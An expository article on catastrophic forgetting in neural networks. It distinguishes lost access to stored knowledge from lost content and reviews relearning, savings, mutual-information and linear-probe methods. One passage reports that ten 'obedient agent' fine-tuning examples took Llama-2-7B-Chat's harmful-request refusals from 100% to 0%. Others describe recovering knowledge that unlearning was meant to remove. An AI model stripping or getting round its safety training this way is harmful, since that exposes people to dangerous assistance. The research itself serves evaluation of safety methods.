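# Access loss and content loss: why equal drops in earlier-task performance can have different causes and different fixes

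## What a falling score on an earlier task can mean

Training a neural network on something new often lowers its score on earlier tasks. The network may have lost the old information and need to be taught it again, which is content loss. Or the information may still be in the network but fail to reach the output, which is access loss. The test score alone doesn't show which has happened. The difference matters to anyone trying to restore the earlier performance, and to anyone who lowered it on purpose, for instance to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

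Suppose two language models each gave the right birth date for nearly everyone on a long list, but after further training each gets only one in ten right. The scores alone don't distinguish the two models, so their developers retrain both briefly on a handful of people from the list and test them on the others. The first model gets nearly all the dates right again, while the second still gets one in ten right and improves only when the developers teach it the missing dates again.

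*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an actual case of quick recovery. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat initially scored 100% on refusing a standard set of harmful requests. Training it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, repeated ten times, lowered that score to 0%. The researchers then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, also repeated ten times, and the score rose to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so they thought it implausible that ten could erase all of its effect. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because refusing is one general habit, and ten examples might teach much of it even to a model that never had it. Birth dates make a cleaner test, because training a model on some people's birth dates doesn't reveal anyone else's.

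### Weights and fine-tuning

A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit passes its signal to others. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Each answer, such as a person's birth date, depends on a great many weights rather than on a single one, and each of those weights also affects many other answers.

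Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a smaller, usually narrower set of data. It reduces error only on the new data, so nothing protects the old answers unless the developer adds a safeguard. In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), full fine-tuning of a Llama 2 model on mathematics problems substantially lowered its scores on three general benchmarks. Developers can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so any drop in the old scores that it causes while attached is purely access loss.

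### What "catastrophic forgetting" has meant

The problem came to wide attention in 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, and then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% by the tenth round, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget when new material competes with old, but in comparable human experiments the decline was fairly gradual, which is why the network's forgetting is called "catastrophic".

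McCloskey and Cohen blamed forgetting on the network's shared weights, which also let it generalize. French explains this geometrically, treating every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space. Learning the first set of patterns brings the network to a point where it gets all of them right, and learning new patterns moves it to another point. The space has cliffs, places where a small change in the weights ruins the network's earlier answers. This suggests that a small change may also bring those answers back.

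French describes the old knowledge as "completely erased", but the early studies measured only outputs. They counted a pattern as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its original value. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon found that networks that failed this test could often relearn the old patterns very quickly, though later work found cases where they could not. Researchers still call any large drop forgetting, whatever its cause.

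### Measuring the drop

Researchers usually measure forgetting by comparing a model's accuracy on an old benchmark before and after new training. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others, so the average can hide both. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks each question separately. It measures forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, the improvement on old material from new training, as the share that go from wrong to right.

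Multiple-choice tests need a further correction, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one after it with no change in what the model has stored. Let a_pre and a_post be the accuracy before and after, and k the number of options. If a model without the answer guesses evenly, then every k − 1 wrong guesses come with one lucky one, so the share of lucky answers beforehand is (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1). Multiplying by the error rate afterwards gives the forgetting to expect from luck alone:

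F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of questions going from right to wrong and 5% going from wrong to right. Lucky guesses account for 2 percentage points of each change, so the net fall of 10 points consists of 13% forgotten and 3% gained. This correction assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after are independent. Either assumption may not hold for real models.

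Even a perfect correction for luck would leave the main ambiguity, which is whether the model has lost knowledge or just failed to produce it. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their adjusted figure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has. They saw signs of this in models trained further on code. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might include the answer somewhere in its reply but continue into program code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

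### The two losses defined

Access loss is a drop in score that occurs even though the information is still in the weights. Changing the input can reverse it, as can a small update that does not supply the missing answers. In content loss, the score drops because the information can no longer be recovered from the weights and has to be supplied again.

The condition about missing answers is necessary because without it, teaching the material afresh would count as recovery, and every loss would be a loss of access. Zheng and colleagues include the same condition in their formal definition of spurious forgetting, which is a performance drop in a model whose underlying knowledge survives. A model learns task A, then task B, and its error on A rises sharply. The researcher then trains it on a third dataset that shares no knowledge with either task. If the error on A returns to its original level,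 the model had kept its knowledge of A. They summarize the idea as task performance equals task alignment plus underlying knowledge, where alignment means the ability to apply the knowledge to the task. The sum is only a loose description, since a model that lacks either one will usually fail.

Decades earlier, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had made a similar distinction for human memory in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They called a memory available if it was in storage, and accessible if it could be retrieved under the conditions of the moment. They read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the records of 929 of them. Each list was grouped into categories of one, two or four words, with the category name read first, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students had to remember only the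 words, not the category names. Half then wrote down the words they could recall on blank numbered lines, while the other half used sheets with the category names printed on them.

Students who were given the category names during the test recalled more words from all nine lists than students who weren't, though the difference on one short list was not significant. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where the names added 19.8 words, a gain of 126%. Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, so what they had stored when the test began must have been equivalent. The students tested without the names also recalled more when they tried again with them, but didn't quite reach the other group's level.

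Guessing explains little of the cues' benefit. A student who reads "four-footed animals" may guess "cow" without remembering it, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from norms for how often people produce each word when they hear its category. On the list where guessing had the best chance of explaining a significant difference, they estimated that it would add about 0.16 words, and the actual advantage was more than ten times as large. With cues, students recalled words from more categories, but they recalled the same number of words from each category they remembered at all.

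The parallel with networks is close when the tester changes only the prompt, because the weights stay the same, as the students' memories did. It is weaker when the tester retrains the network, because retraining changes the weights that the tester is trying to examine.

### A strict test for missing content

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact condition for content to be gone. They wrote it for unlearning, which is deliberate training or editing meant to make a model lose chosen information, but it suits any later training equally well. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the process that alters them. The content is gone if and only if

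I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Their example is the founding date of the World Health Organization, which is 1948 but could easily have been 1949. It involves many alternative histories, half with each date, in which the training text always reports that history's date correctly. In each history, engineers train a model and then apply U. An investigator receives one set of altered weights and must work out which date they came from. If no method can do better than guessing at random, the mutual information is zero. The weights will differ between histories anyway because training involves randomness, so only differences associated with the date count.

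A two-way question like this carries one bit of information. If some way of questioning the altered weights yields the right year in 90% of histories, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 bits, so the weights must still hold at least 0.53 bits. Because history can't be rerun, researchers use many independent facts in place of many histories. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on facts left out of the retraining (held-out recovery) as a rough guide to the mutual information.

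The condition applies only to answers that nobody could guess. General knowledge is enough to know that the World Health Organization was not founded a million years ago, and no process could remove that inference without also removing much other knowledge. Related facts cause a similar problem, since anyone who reads that the organization's tenth anniversary was in 1958 can work out the founding year.

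The condition is also far stricter than any laboratory test. Suppose somebody shuffles all of a network's weights by a fixed rule. The output turns to noise, and no prompt or brief retraining will help. Yet the mutual information has not changed, because anyone who has the rule can undo the shuffle. The network would therefore fail every ordinary test even though, by the strict condition, it has lost nothing.

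### Why the practical line is a matter of degree

Working definitions of access loss and content loss therefore depend on what a tester can recover with reasonable effort. Sometimes rewording the prompt is enough. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many unlearning methods appear to succeed because they disrupt the model's focus on the keywords that support the right answer. Emphasizing those keywords in the prompt recovers the "forgotten" knowledge.

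In other cases, recovery requires a change to the weights, but the change has little to do with the lost material. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports on a model that could describe photographs until its developers trained it to count objects. It then responded to a request to describe a picture of a bed by saying that there was one pillow in the image. Further training on a different and more varied task restored its captions. The model evidently still had the concept of a pillow but was answering every question as if it were about counting.

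A loss is hardest to classify when the model has to be retrained on the lost items themselves but relearns them faster than it first learned them. Something from the original training has survived, though perhaps not the answers. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so the number of training steps alone cannot show whether information was hidden or removed.

Researchers differ on how much the retraining data may overlap with the facts under test. Zheng and colleagues allow no overlap. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses a looser standard in its main experiments, where retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set (the data whose influence unlearning should remove) restored performance. In a further experiment, the retraining data came only from material the model was supposed to keep or from an unrelated dataset, and the loss then seemed irreversible.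 According to the paper, precise thresholds are hard to set and vary with the unlearning method and the difficulty of the task. "Irreversible" in such results is best read as irreversible by the methods tried, since another method might still recover the information. A successful recovery shows that the information was present, provided the retraining did not leak the answers.

A single drop can also involve both losses. If a model goes from 100 correct answers to 10, and retraining on unrelated items brings it back to 60, then at least 50 of the 90 missing answers were still in the weights. The other 40 may be gone, or a better method might recover them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a sudden, reversible loss of access overlapped with a slow erosion of individual facts within single training runs.

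### Forgetting as lost predictive information

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, offer a general definition that does without tasks and benchmarks. Their idea is to train a learner on its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new to it, so on average its predictions ought to stay the same, and any change means that it has lost something. To estimate the effect, they copy the learner many times, let each copy train for k steps on targets drawn from its own predictions, and average the results. The propensity to forget at time t is

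Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ qₖ*)

where q is the learner's distribution of predictions at the start, qₖ* is the average after the k steps, and D measures how far apart the two are.

This separates forgetting from backward transfer and from justified changes of belief. It also means that changing the weights is not in itself forgetting. Sanati and colleagues prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule without approximation, has zero propensity to forget even though its parameters change with each observation. Neural networks trained by gradient descent did forget in every setting the researchers studied, even where the kind of data never changed, and training was often most efficient at a moderate level of forgetting.

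The definition does not separate access loss from content loss, because it depends only on predictions. In a thought experiment, Sanati and colleagues swap the output labels of a perfect two-way classifier without changing its weights. They count this as forgetting because the predictions have changed. Under the mutual-information condition, it is not forgetting, because the classifier is now wrong every time and anyone who reverses its answers will be right every time.

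## Relearning tests and the shape of recovery curves

To find out what a network has kept after its score falls, researchers can retrain it on the old material and record how quickly the score returns. Psychologists developed this method on people long before anyone tried it on networks, and they had some of the same problems with it.

### Savings in human memory

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments on his own memory. He learned a list of nonsense syllables, learned it again after a delay, and counted the trials he needed each time. As MacLeod recounts in *The Six R's of Remembering*, he took a smaller count on the second occasion as evidence that he had retained something from the first. Psychologists call the reduction savings. As a proportion it is

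Savings = (T_first − T_again) / T_first

where T is the amount of practice it takes to reach a set standard. In a 2015 replication by Murre and Dros, which Crump Lab's *8 Memory I* describes, a row of 13 syllables took 30 to 32 attempts on average to learn the first time. If relearning a row took 18 attempts instead of 30, the savings would be 40%. The learner need not remember ever having seen the row, so the measure can pick up traces that a person has no idea are there.

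The formula's weakness is that it compares one learner at two different times. Someone who has spent weeks on nonsense syllables may have become better at learning them, which would also lower T_again. In the 1970s Thomas Nelson avoided this problem by comparing old and new material in the same session. Groninger and Groninger (1980) describe his procedure in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*. People learn pairs of a number and a noun, such as 17 and "queen", and return later for a test. The experimenter leaves some of the missed pairs unchanged and shuffles the rest, so that each number gets a different noun. Everyone then studies the whole list again. The numbers and nouns are equally familiar in both sets of pairs, so any advantage for the unchanged pairs must come from the original link. In 1978 Nelson found such an advantage even for pairs that people could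 neither recall nor recognize.

Groninger and Groninger suspected that the earlier experiment favoured savings over recognition because the subjects had learned the pairs by recall and the savings test also measured recall. They therefore had 35 students learn 20 pairs by recognition and brought them back two to four weeks later. For pairs that the students could neither recall nor recognize, they recalled 38.3% of the old pairs after one new study trial, against 25.3% of the shuffled ones. When they had unlimited time to answer, the gap shrank to 7 points and was only marginally significant. The gap was much wider for pairs that they had recognized but not recalled, at 60% against 27%.

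This result could mean that the old link was too weak to use until the new trial strengthened it, or that the trial restored a route to a memory that was still intact. For example, a student who had first linked 49 to "money" through the gold rush of 1849 might have lost the step from 49 to the gold rush and recovered it only on seeing 49 and "money" together. Savings in networks are ambiguous in the same way.

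*Forgotten but Not Gone* (MacLeod, 1988) applied the method to pictures and words. Savings can also indicate what kind of information has lasted. *Bilingual Episodic Memory* (MacLeod, 1976) tested bilingual people on words they had learned five weeks earlier and could no longer recall. Relearning was easier when the meaning stayed the same than when it changed. Switching the word's language, for example from "horse" to "cheval", made no significant difference. The participants had apparently retained the concept and not the word.

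### Relearning in the first network studies

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, brought the savings test to neural networks. They rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's adding network and trained it on sums involving a one, then on sums involving a two until it got few of the first set right. They then retrained it on the first set together with new sums involving a three. If the second stage had erased what the network learned from the first set, it should have learned both sets at the same rate.

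The network quickly relearned the old sums, the ones. Its accuracy on them rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes through the retraining set, and to 97.5% after five. But over those five passes it did about as well on the threes, which were new to it. It made significantly fewer errors on the ones only when the comparison covered the first 25 passes. The two sets were equally hard for a separate network that learned both from scratch, so the difference was real savings. Those savings were much smaller than the jump from 12.5% to 86.3% suggests, because a network that had already spent 80 passes on addition could learn almost any new sums quickly.

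The paper also reports a demonstration without such a comparison. After a model had learned to pronounce 2,897 words, 20 trials on "pint" made it worse at "tint", and two trials on "tint" more than reversed the decline. Two trials might have helped as much with a similar word that the model had never been trained on, so the speed alone is weak evidence. Any relearning test needs a never-trained reference, which can be a comparable model or, as in this case, a comparable set of items without the earlier training.

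### Recovery of items that nobody retrained

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 random associations, each linking one string of ten binary digits to another, and then disturbed its weights by teaching it five more. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100, the other 50 improved almost as much early in retraining. The effect held even when they retrained it on only ten. This was surprising because the associations were random, so the retrained ones contained no information about the others.

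Hinton and Plaut explain this with a network that has only two weights, so each setting of the weights is a point on a plane. The settings that satisfy one association form a line, and the settings that satisfy another form a second line. After training, the network sits where the lines cross. Suppose later learning moves it away in a random direction. Retraining on the first association moves it straight towards the first line. From most positions, that step also brings it closer to the second line, because both lines pass through the point where it sat before the later learning.

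For larger networks without hidden units (the units between input and output), they calculate how much an unretrained association should gain at the start of retraining, relative to a retrained one. If the experimenter retrains m associations, and a step that helps one of them helps any other a fraction c as much, the ratio is

mc / (1 + (m − 1)c)

For random inputs made of zeros and ones, c is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.94 with 50 retrained associations and 0.77 with ten. These figures apply only to the earliest, smallest steps, and the benefit to the other associations shrinks as retraining goes on. The benefit also depends on how the inputs overlap. If their values average zero, two random inputs in a large network have almost no overlap, so retraining on one does little for the other.

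Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, distinguish recovery from generalization, either of which can improve performance on unretrained items. Recovery depends on the original learning, whereas a network may generalize to an item it never learned by inferring it from similar ones. They found recovery without any generalization in networks with hidden units. When they varied the learning conditions, the weights of networks that recovered more also moved further back towards their original values.

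Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove a stronger result for linear networks. They assume that forgetting acts like random noise on the weights and that the network has at least as many weights as associations. Relearning some associations is then more likely than not to improve the others, and the improvement lasts. Under their simplest assumptions, relearning n₂ associations in a network of n weights removes, on average, n₂/n of the error on each of the others. Relearning 90 associations therefore removes an average of 90% of that error in a network of 100 weights, but only 9% in one of 1,000.

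The proof covers only linear networks, so it is only a guide for language models. If random noise were spread across all the weights of a billion-weight model, relearning 100 facts should restore almost none of the others. When a short retraining run brings back thousands of other facts, the damage has probably affected them all in much the same way, so undoing it for a few undoes it for the rest.

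Training on unrelated material can also improve performance on the original set. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) used the same kind of network as Hinton and Plaut and disturbed it in the same way, but then trained it on five further associations unrelated to the original 100. Performance on the original set improved in 63.4% of 380 runs after one pass through the new material. By the sixth pass the share had fallen below half. When they added random noise to the weights instead of disturbing them by training, the share stayed above half for all 50 passes. Their explanation is again geometric. In a space with very many dimensions, a path from a disturbed position towards almost any distant point at first moves a little closer to the old position.

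Harvey and Stone counted how often performance improved, not by how much, so the gains may have been tiny. A small rise on unretrained items also does not prove that the retraining material contributed to it. Stone and Jupp prove that relearning some old associations should on average help the remaining old ones more than learning new associations does. A good experiment can therefore include a control run that trains the model on unrelated material for the same number of steps, and attribute only the difference in improvement between the two runs to relearning the old items.

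Evidence from people is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Stone and two colleagues, volunteers learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard, forgot some of them, and then relearned a portion. They then also remembered the positions they had not relearned. Stone and Jupp also cite a study that looked for this effect and did not find it.

### The curves that each loss predicts

If a model has lost only access to old facts, something that affects many facts at once is keeping them from the output, and a few updates should remove it. A graph of accuracy on old facts against the amount of retraining should therefore rise steeply from the first updates, both for facts in the retraining set and for those left out of it.

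If the model has lost the content, each fact has to be taught again. The model should learn the facts in the retraining set at the same rate as a reference model that was never trained on them. Its performance on the other facts should stay the same, apart from any small gain the reference also makes on facts it hasn't been taught.

When both losses are present, accuracy on the left-out facts should rise quickly and then plateau below its original level. The facts that are still missing should return only as the tester teaches them.

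Real curves will be less tidy than these idealized shapes, and the early network studies show why. When old content is only partly eroded, retraining some items can somewhat improve performance on others, as in Hinton and Plaut's network, where learning five new associations had disturbed the weights that stored the old ones. Scores can also rise without any retraining on old material. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, recall of old facts collapsed during training on new ones, then partly returned as that training continued. A tester who started retraining at the low point might have attributed this recovery to the retraining. Continuing the new training for the same number of steps in a second copy of the model would guard against that mistake.

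Testers use two designs, which provide different evidence. One retrains the model on the same items it has lost. Because this supplies the missing answers, the model will eventually relearn the items regardless of what it had kept, so only the speed of relearning is informative. Relearning faster than the reference model shows that something survived from the earlier training, though not necessarily the answers.

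The other design, used in the birth-date example, retrains the model on a random subset of the old items and tests it on the rest, which are similar items with unrelated answers. If the model recovers more of the held-out answers than guessing explains, the extra answers must have been in the weights. A failure is harder to interpret, because the answers may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short, too narrow, or so aggressive that it caused further damage.

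A single run can serve both designs if the tester records accuracy on the retrained and held-out facts separately. Averaging the two would hide the one comparison that distinguishes answers that were still stored but inaccessible from newly taught ones.

### Estimating the share of a loss that is access

In a hypothetical example, two models each fall from 90% to 30% on a set of old facts after further training. The developers retrain both on 100 of those facts and test them on the rest. The first model gets 84% of the held-out facts right and the second gets 33%. The developers also give the same retraining to a reference model that never learned any of the facts. Its accuracy on the held-out facts rises by 3 points, perhaps because it has learned what form the answers take.

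A rough estimate of the share of the loss that was access is

Access share = (recovered − fallen − reference gain) / (original − fallen)

This gives (84 − 30 − 3)/(90 − 30), or 85%, for the first model and (33 − 30 − 3)/(90 − 30), or 0%, for the second. A third model that jumped to 57% and then stopped improving would score 40%.

The estimate assumes that the held-out facts are a random sample of the old ones and that their answers can't be inferred from the retraining set. It also subtracts the reference model's full gain, which assumes that practice with the format helped both models equally. This may subtract too much, since a model that already gets 30% right presumably knows the format and has less to gain from practising it. Finally, the estimate assumes that retraining destroyed none of the held-out facts; if it destroyed some, the true share is higher.

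Another method might recover some of the remaining 15% of the first model's drop, so that figure doesn't measure content loss. Similarly, the second model's zero means only that this retraining recovered nothing beyond what the reference gained.

Sampling error also matters, particularly at the low end. With 200 held-out facts, an accuracy of 33% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is more than the second model's whole rise. Testing the same facts before and after retraining reduces the problem, as does testing more facts.

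### A controlled test on single facts

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) measures savings by retraining Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model from Alibaba, on the facts it has lost. It tests whether the model relearns a fact faster because it once knew that particular fact, or only because the name, the answer and the type of question are familiar.

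Zhou invented 576 facts by combining six relations, eight possible answers for each relation and twelve names for each answer. One, for example, is that Myrorak has the element zoridium. Before settling on the list, Zhou dropped the 12.6% of candidate facts for which the untrained model already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou used 384 of the final facts to tune the procedure and the other 192 for the main results.

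Each fact had one of three histories, which differed in what the model read about it:

| History | Statements about the example fact |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha; Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

In the Control history, training included the name and the answer as often as in the Learned history, but never together. The Wrong history also included the question about Myrorak's element, paired with a false answer. Zhou rotated the facts through the histories in separate training runs, so that each fact could be compared with itself under different histories. The runs stopped only when the model passed a set of checks, such as giving at least 90% of the Learned answers exactly.

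All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no replay of the old ones. At chosen points, Zhou copied the weights and retrained a separate copy on each fact. Zhou trained each copy on two repeated statements of the correct answer for up to 64 updates and tested it with differently worded questions.

The measure of success was the log-odds of the right answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right answer, as a share of its probability for all eight valid answers. Then

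L = log(p / (1 − p))

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Comparing only the eight valid answers prevents a general drift in the model's style from counting as forgetting. For each fact, Zhou took the rise in L from its level just before retraining and averaged it over the readings after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The savings are the average rise for Learned facts minus the average rise for Control facts.

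After 100 steps of the stream, the savings averaged 0.177 nats across three random seeds (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162). A gain of 0.177 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.19, which would raise its probability from 50% to 54%. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had nearly vanished by the sixteenth, when both groups had learned the facts.

Zhou also converted the result into updates. A further set of 192 invented facts, which the model had never seen in any form, took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 0.9. Learned facts reached it about 0.69 updates sooner than Control facts, a saving of roughly 18% of the updates needed to learn the new facts. This differs slightly from Ebbinghaus's proportion, because the saving is measured against Control facts but divided by the updates for new ones. The percentage is also less certain than the result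 in nats, because its margin of error included zero for one of the three seeds.

The Wrong history tested whether practice with the question could explain the advantage. Wrong facts gained 0.002 nats less than Control facts on average, so there was no sign that it could. But the false answer may have interfered with the true one and cancelled out a benefit from practice. Including practice with the question but no false answer would settle this, and Zhou leaves that to future work.

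### Incomplete forgetting and a failed margin

Zhou had hoped to compare models that behaved identically before retraining, but at the test point the Learned facts still led the Control facts by 0.38 to 0.43 nats, more than twice the savings. A harsher procedure, which overwrote the facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate, reduced the lead to about 0.09. But it damaged the model so badly that the model chose among the answers at chance, whether or not it had learned the fact before, so Zhou discarded the procedure.

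The remaining lead is a problem because facts that start higher might also rise faster. Zhou adjusted for it statistically in two ways, by estimating what the savings would be for facts on which the Learned history had no remaining lead, and by comparing facts that started at the same level. The savings stayed positive under both adjustments and were usually larger than before. Both adjustments can extrapolate beyond the observed facts, so they weaken the objection without removing it.

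The starting level can also distort results in the other direction. At the beginning of the stream, before the model had forgotten much, the same calculation gave savings of −4.89 nats. The model still knew the Learned facts, so they had almost no room to rise, while the Control facts had plenty. From step 50 to step 250, savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats, even though the lead in the answers shrank and then partly recovered. Over that range, the drop in the answers was a poor guide to how much the earlier learning still helped.

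Zhou had also set a formal test of equivalence, which counted two histories as equivalent if their Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was at most 0.03. No usable version of the experiment got below about 0.042. Zhou then measured models that had the same history and differed only in their random seed, and even those were at least 0.040 apart on average, so the margin was too strict for a model to match a rerun of itself. The failure therefore doesn't show that the Learned and Control models were meaningfully different, but Zhou can't claim that they were equivalent either. Researchers planning such a test should measure the variation between seeds before choosing the margin.

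The study used one small model, invented facts and three seeds. Within those limits, its results are good evidence that a model can relearn a specific fact slightly faster because it was trained on that fact before.

### How small savings fit with near-total recovery

A saving of only 18% doesn't contradict experiments in which brief retraining restores almost everything, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, because the results measure different things.

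Zhou's facts took very few updates to learn. If a new fact takes about four updates, retained knowledge can save at most four, and a hidden fact may still need two or three before the model can recall it. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this limit, because a fact that returns without appearing in the retraining set needed no updates of its own and counts as fully recovered.

The retraining also differed, because each of Zhou's copies was retrained on a single fact. If a disturbance common to all the facts was hiding them, each copy had to correct it from one example. Retraining on 100 facts at once gives much clearer evidence of what they have in common, and the correction then helps recover every other fact the disturbance had hidden.

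Zhou's comparison is also deliberately strict. It subtracts the help from familiar names and answers, as well as the lead that the Learned facts still had before retraining. Both are remnants of the earlier training, and a study of held-out recovery would still include at least the second in the model's score.

Training on 3,000 new facts of a similar kind may also have eroded the old ones, even if training on ten examples of obedient behaviour does not. A weakened memory would produce modest savings. We cannot tell from the published results whether the memory was weakened or was intact but hidden, because Zhou did not test whether retraining one fact restores another. Retraining a model on half of the Learned facts together and testing it on the other half would do much to settle the question.

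### Other reasons for a steep or flat curve

Some gains on held-out facts come from practice with the format. Fine-tuning may leave a model answering in the wrong style, and a few examples of the right style will raise its score on every fact it can still access, which counts as recovered access. But the same examples can also teach the model to guess better. Once it has seen enough of Zhou's facts to know the eight possible elements, it can guess correctly one time in eight without knowing anything about Myrorak. A never-trained reference makes this gain too, provided that it gets identical retraining and starts out no better at the format. Answers that people could guess from general knowledge, or from a name that suggests a nationality, are best left out of the test.

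A reference that has never seen the names in the facts has to learn them along with the facts, which makes the fallen model's relearning look faster than it should. Nelson's shuffled pairs and Zhou's Control history both address this by making the parts of each fact equally familiar and varying only the link between them. Few studies of large models can do the same, because nobody knows exactly what data those models were originally trained on.

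The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can by itself change whether a test indicates access loss or content loss. If the rate is very low, a short run may end before it restores access. If it is very high, training may teach the retrained facts while destroying the held-out ones, which will look like content loss. Zhou used a single rate throughout and warns that the 18% figure applies to that procedure, not to the facts or the model in general. A tester can try several rates, choose the best one using a separate set of old facts, and select the rate for the reference in the same way.

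Models can also become faster learners in general. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained a network to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether one of them was red. They introduced ten tasks in turn, each time retraining the network on all the tasks so far until it reached 95% accuracy on every one. Old tasks took less and less retraining, but from the third task onwards, each new task also became easier to learn than the one before. Computing savings from the first task alone, by Ebbinghaus's formula, would therefore have attributed some of the benefit of general experience to memory. The second task took longer to learn than the first, so an experiment with only two tasks could have understated what the network remembered. Comparing relearning with how quickly the network learns something new at the same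 point, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with their threes, corrects for both errors.

Developers sometimes want retraining to be slow. A method for removing dangerous knowledge may leave the model hard to train with ordinary updates, and the resulting flat recovery curve looks just like content loss. To check for this, a tester can invent facts on the same topic and teach them to both the altered model and an unaltered one. If the altered model learns them much more slowly, the method has made it resistant to training on that topic, and its slow relearning of the old facts is not evidence that they are gone.

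## Reading old tasks from a network's internal states

Relearning tests change the network's weights. Researchers can instead leave the weights alone and examine the numbers the network computes between input and output. If those numbers still differ systematically between the categories of an old task, the network retains information useful for that task, even when its answers are wrong.

### How a linear probe works

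An image classifier passes each picture through a series of layers, each of which computes a set of numbers called activations. The activations from the last layer before the output are the picture's features. The output layer, or head, multiplies the features by its weights to give each category a score, and the category with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

To build a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs labelled pictures from the old task through it and records their features. The researcher then fits a new linear classifier to those features and labels and tests it on other pictures from the same task. The probe has the same mathematical form as the head. If the probe succeeds where the head fails, the features still separate the old categories, but the head no longer maps them to the right ones.

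Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Shuffling the order of the features just before they enter the head would ruin the network's answers. The features would still carry the same information, so a probe trained on them would recover all of the lost performance.

The method therefore yields two measurements. Let A_jj be the network's accuracy on task j just after learning it, and A_ij its accuracy on the same task after a later training session i. Let A* stand for the accuracy of a probe fitted afresh at each of those points. The two changes are

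Change in the network's own accuracy = A_ij − A_jj

Change in probe accuracy = A*_ij − A*_jj

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a drop in probe accuracy deep forgetting. Damage to the features usually lowers the network's own accuracy too, so the loss that a probe can recover is roughly the first drop minus the second.

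### Early findings in image classifiers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks of three standard designs on five of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then on the other five. Each set of categories had its own head. Afterwards they fitted a linear classifier to activations from throughout the network, and measured how well it sorted pictures from the first set:

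| Accuracy on the first five categories | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear classifier on the activations after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network's activations | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The last row is a control for the number of activations. A network produces far more activations than a picture has pixels, and with enough numbers per picture a linear classifier may separate the categories even if training contributed nothing. Networks with random weights produce just as many activations, but the classifiers fitted to them did much worse, so the number of activations alone does not explain the recovery. The control doesn't rule out that training on the second task helped, because a network with random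 weights has learned neither set of categories.

The damage was concentrated near the output. After the second task, the linear classifier relied less on the final layers and more on earlier ones. When Ramasesh and colleagues reset the final layers' weights to their values from before the second task, accuracy on the first task rose much more than when they reset the earliest layers.

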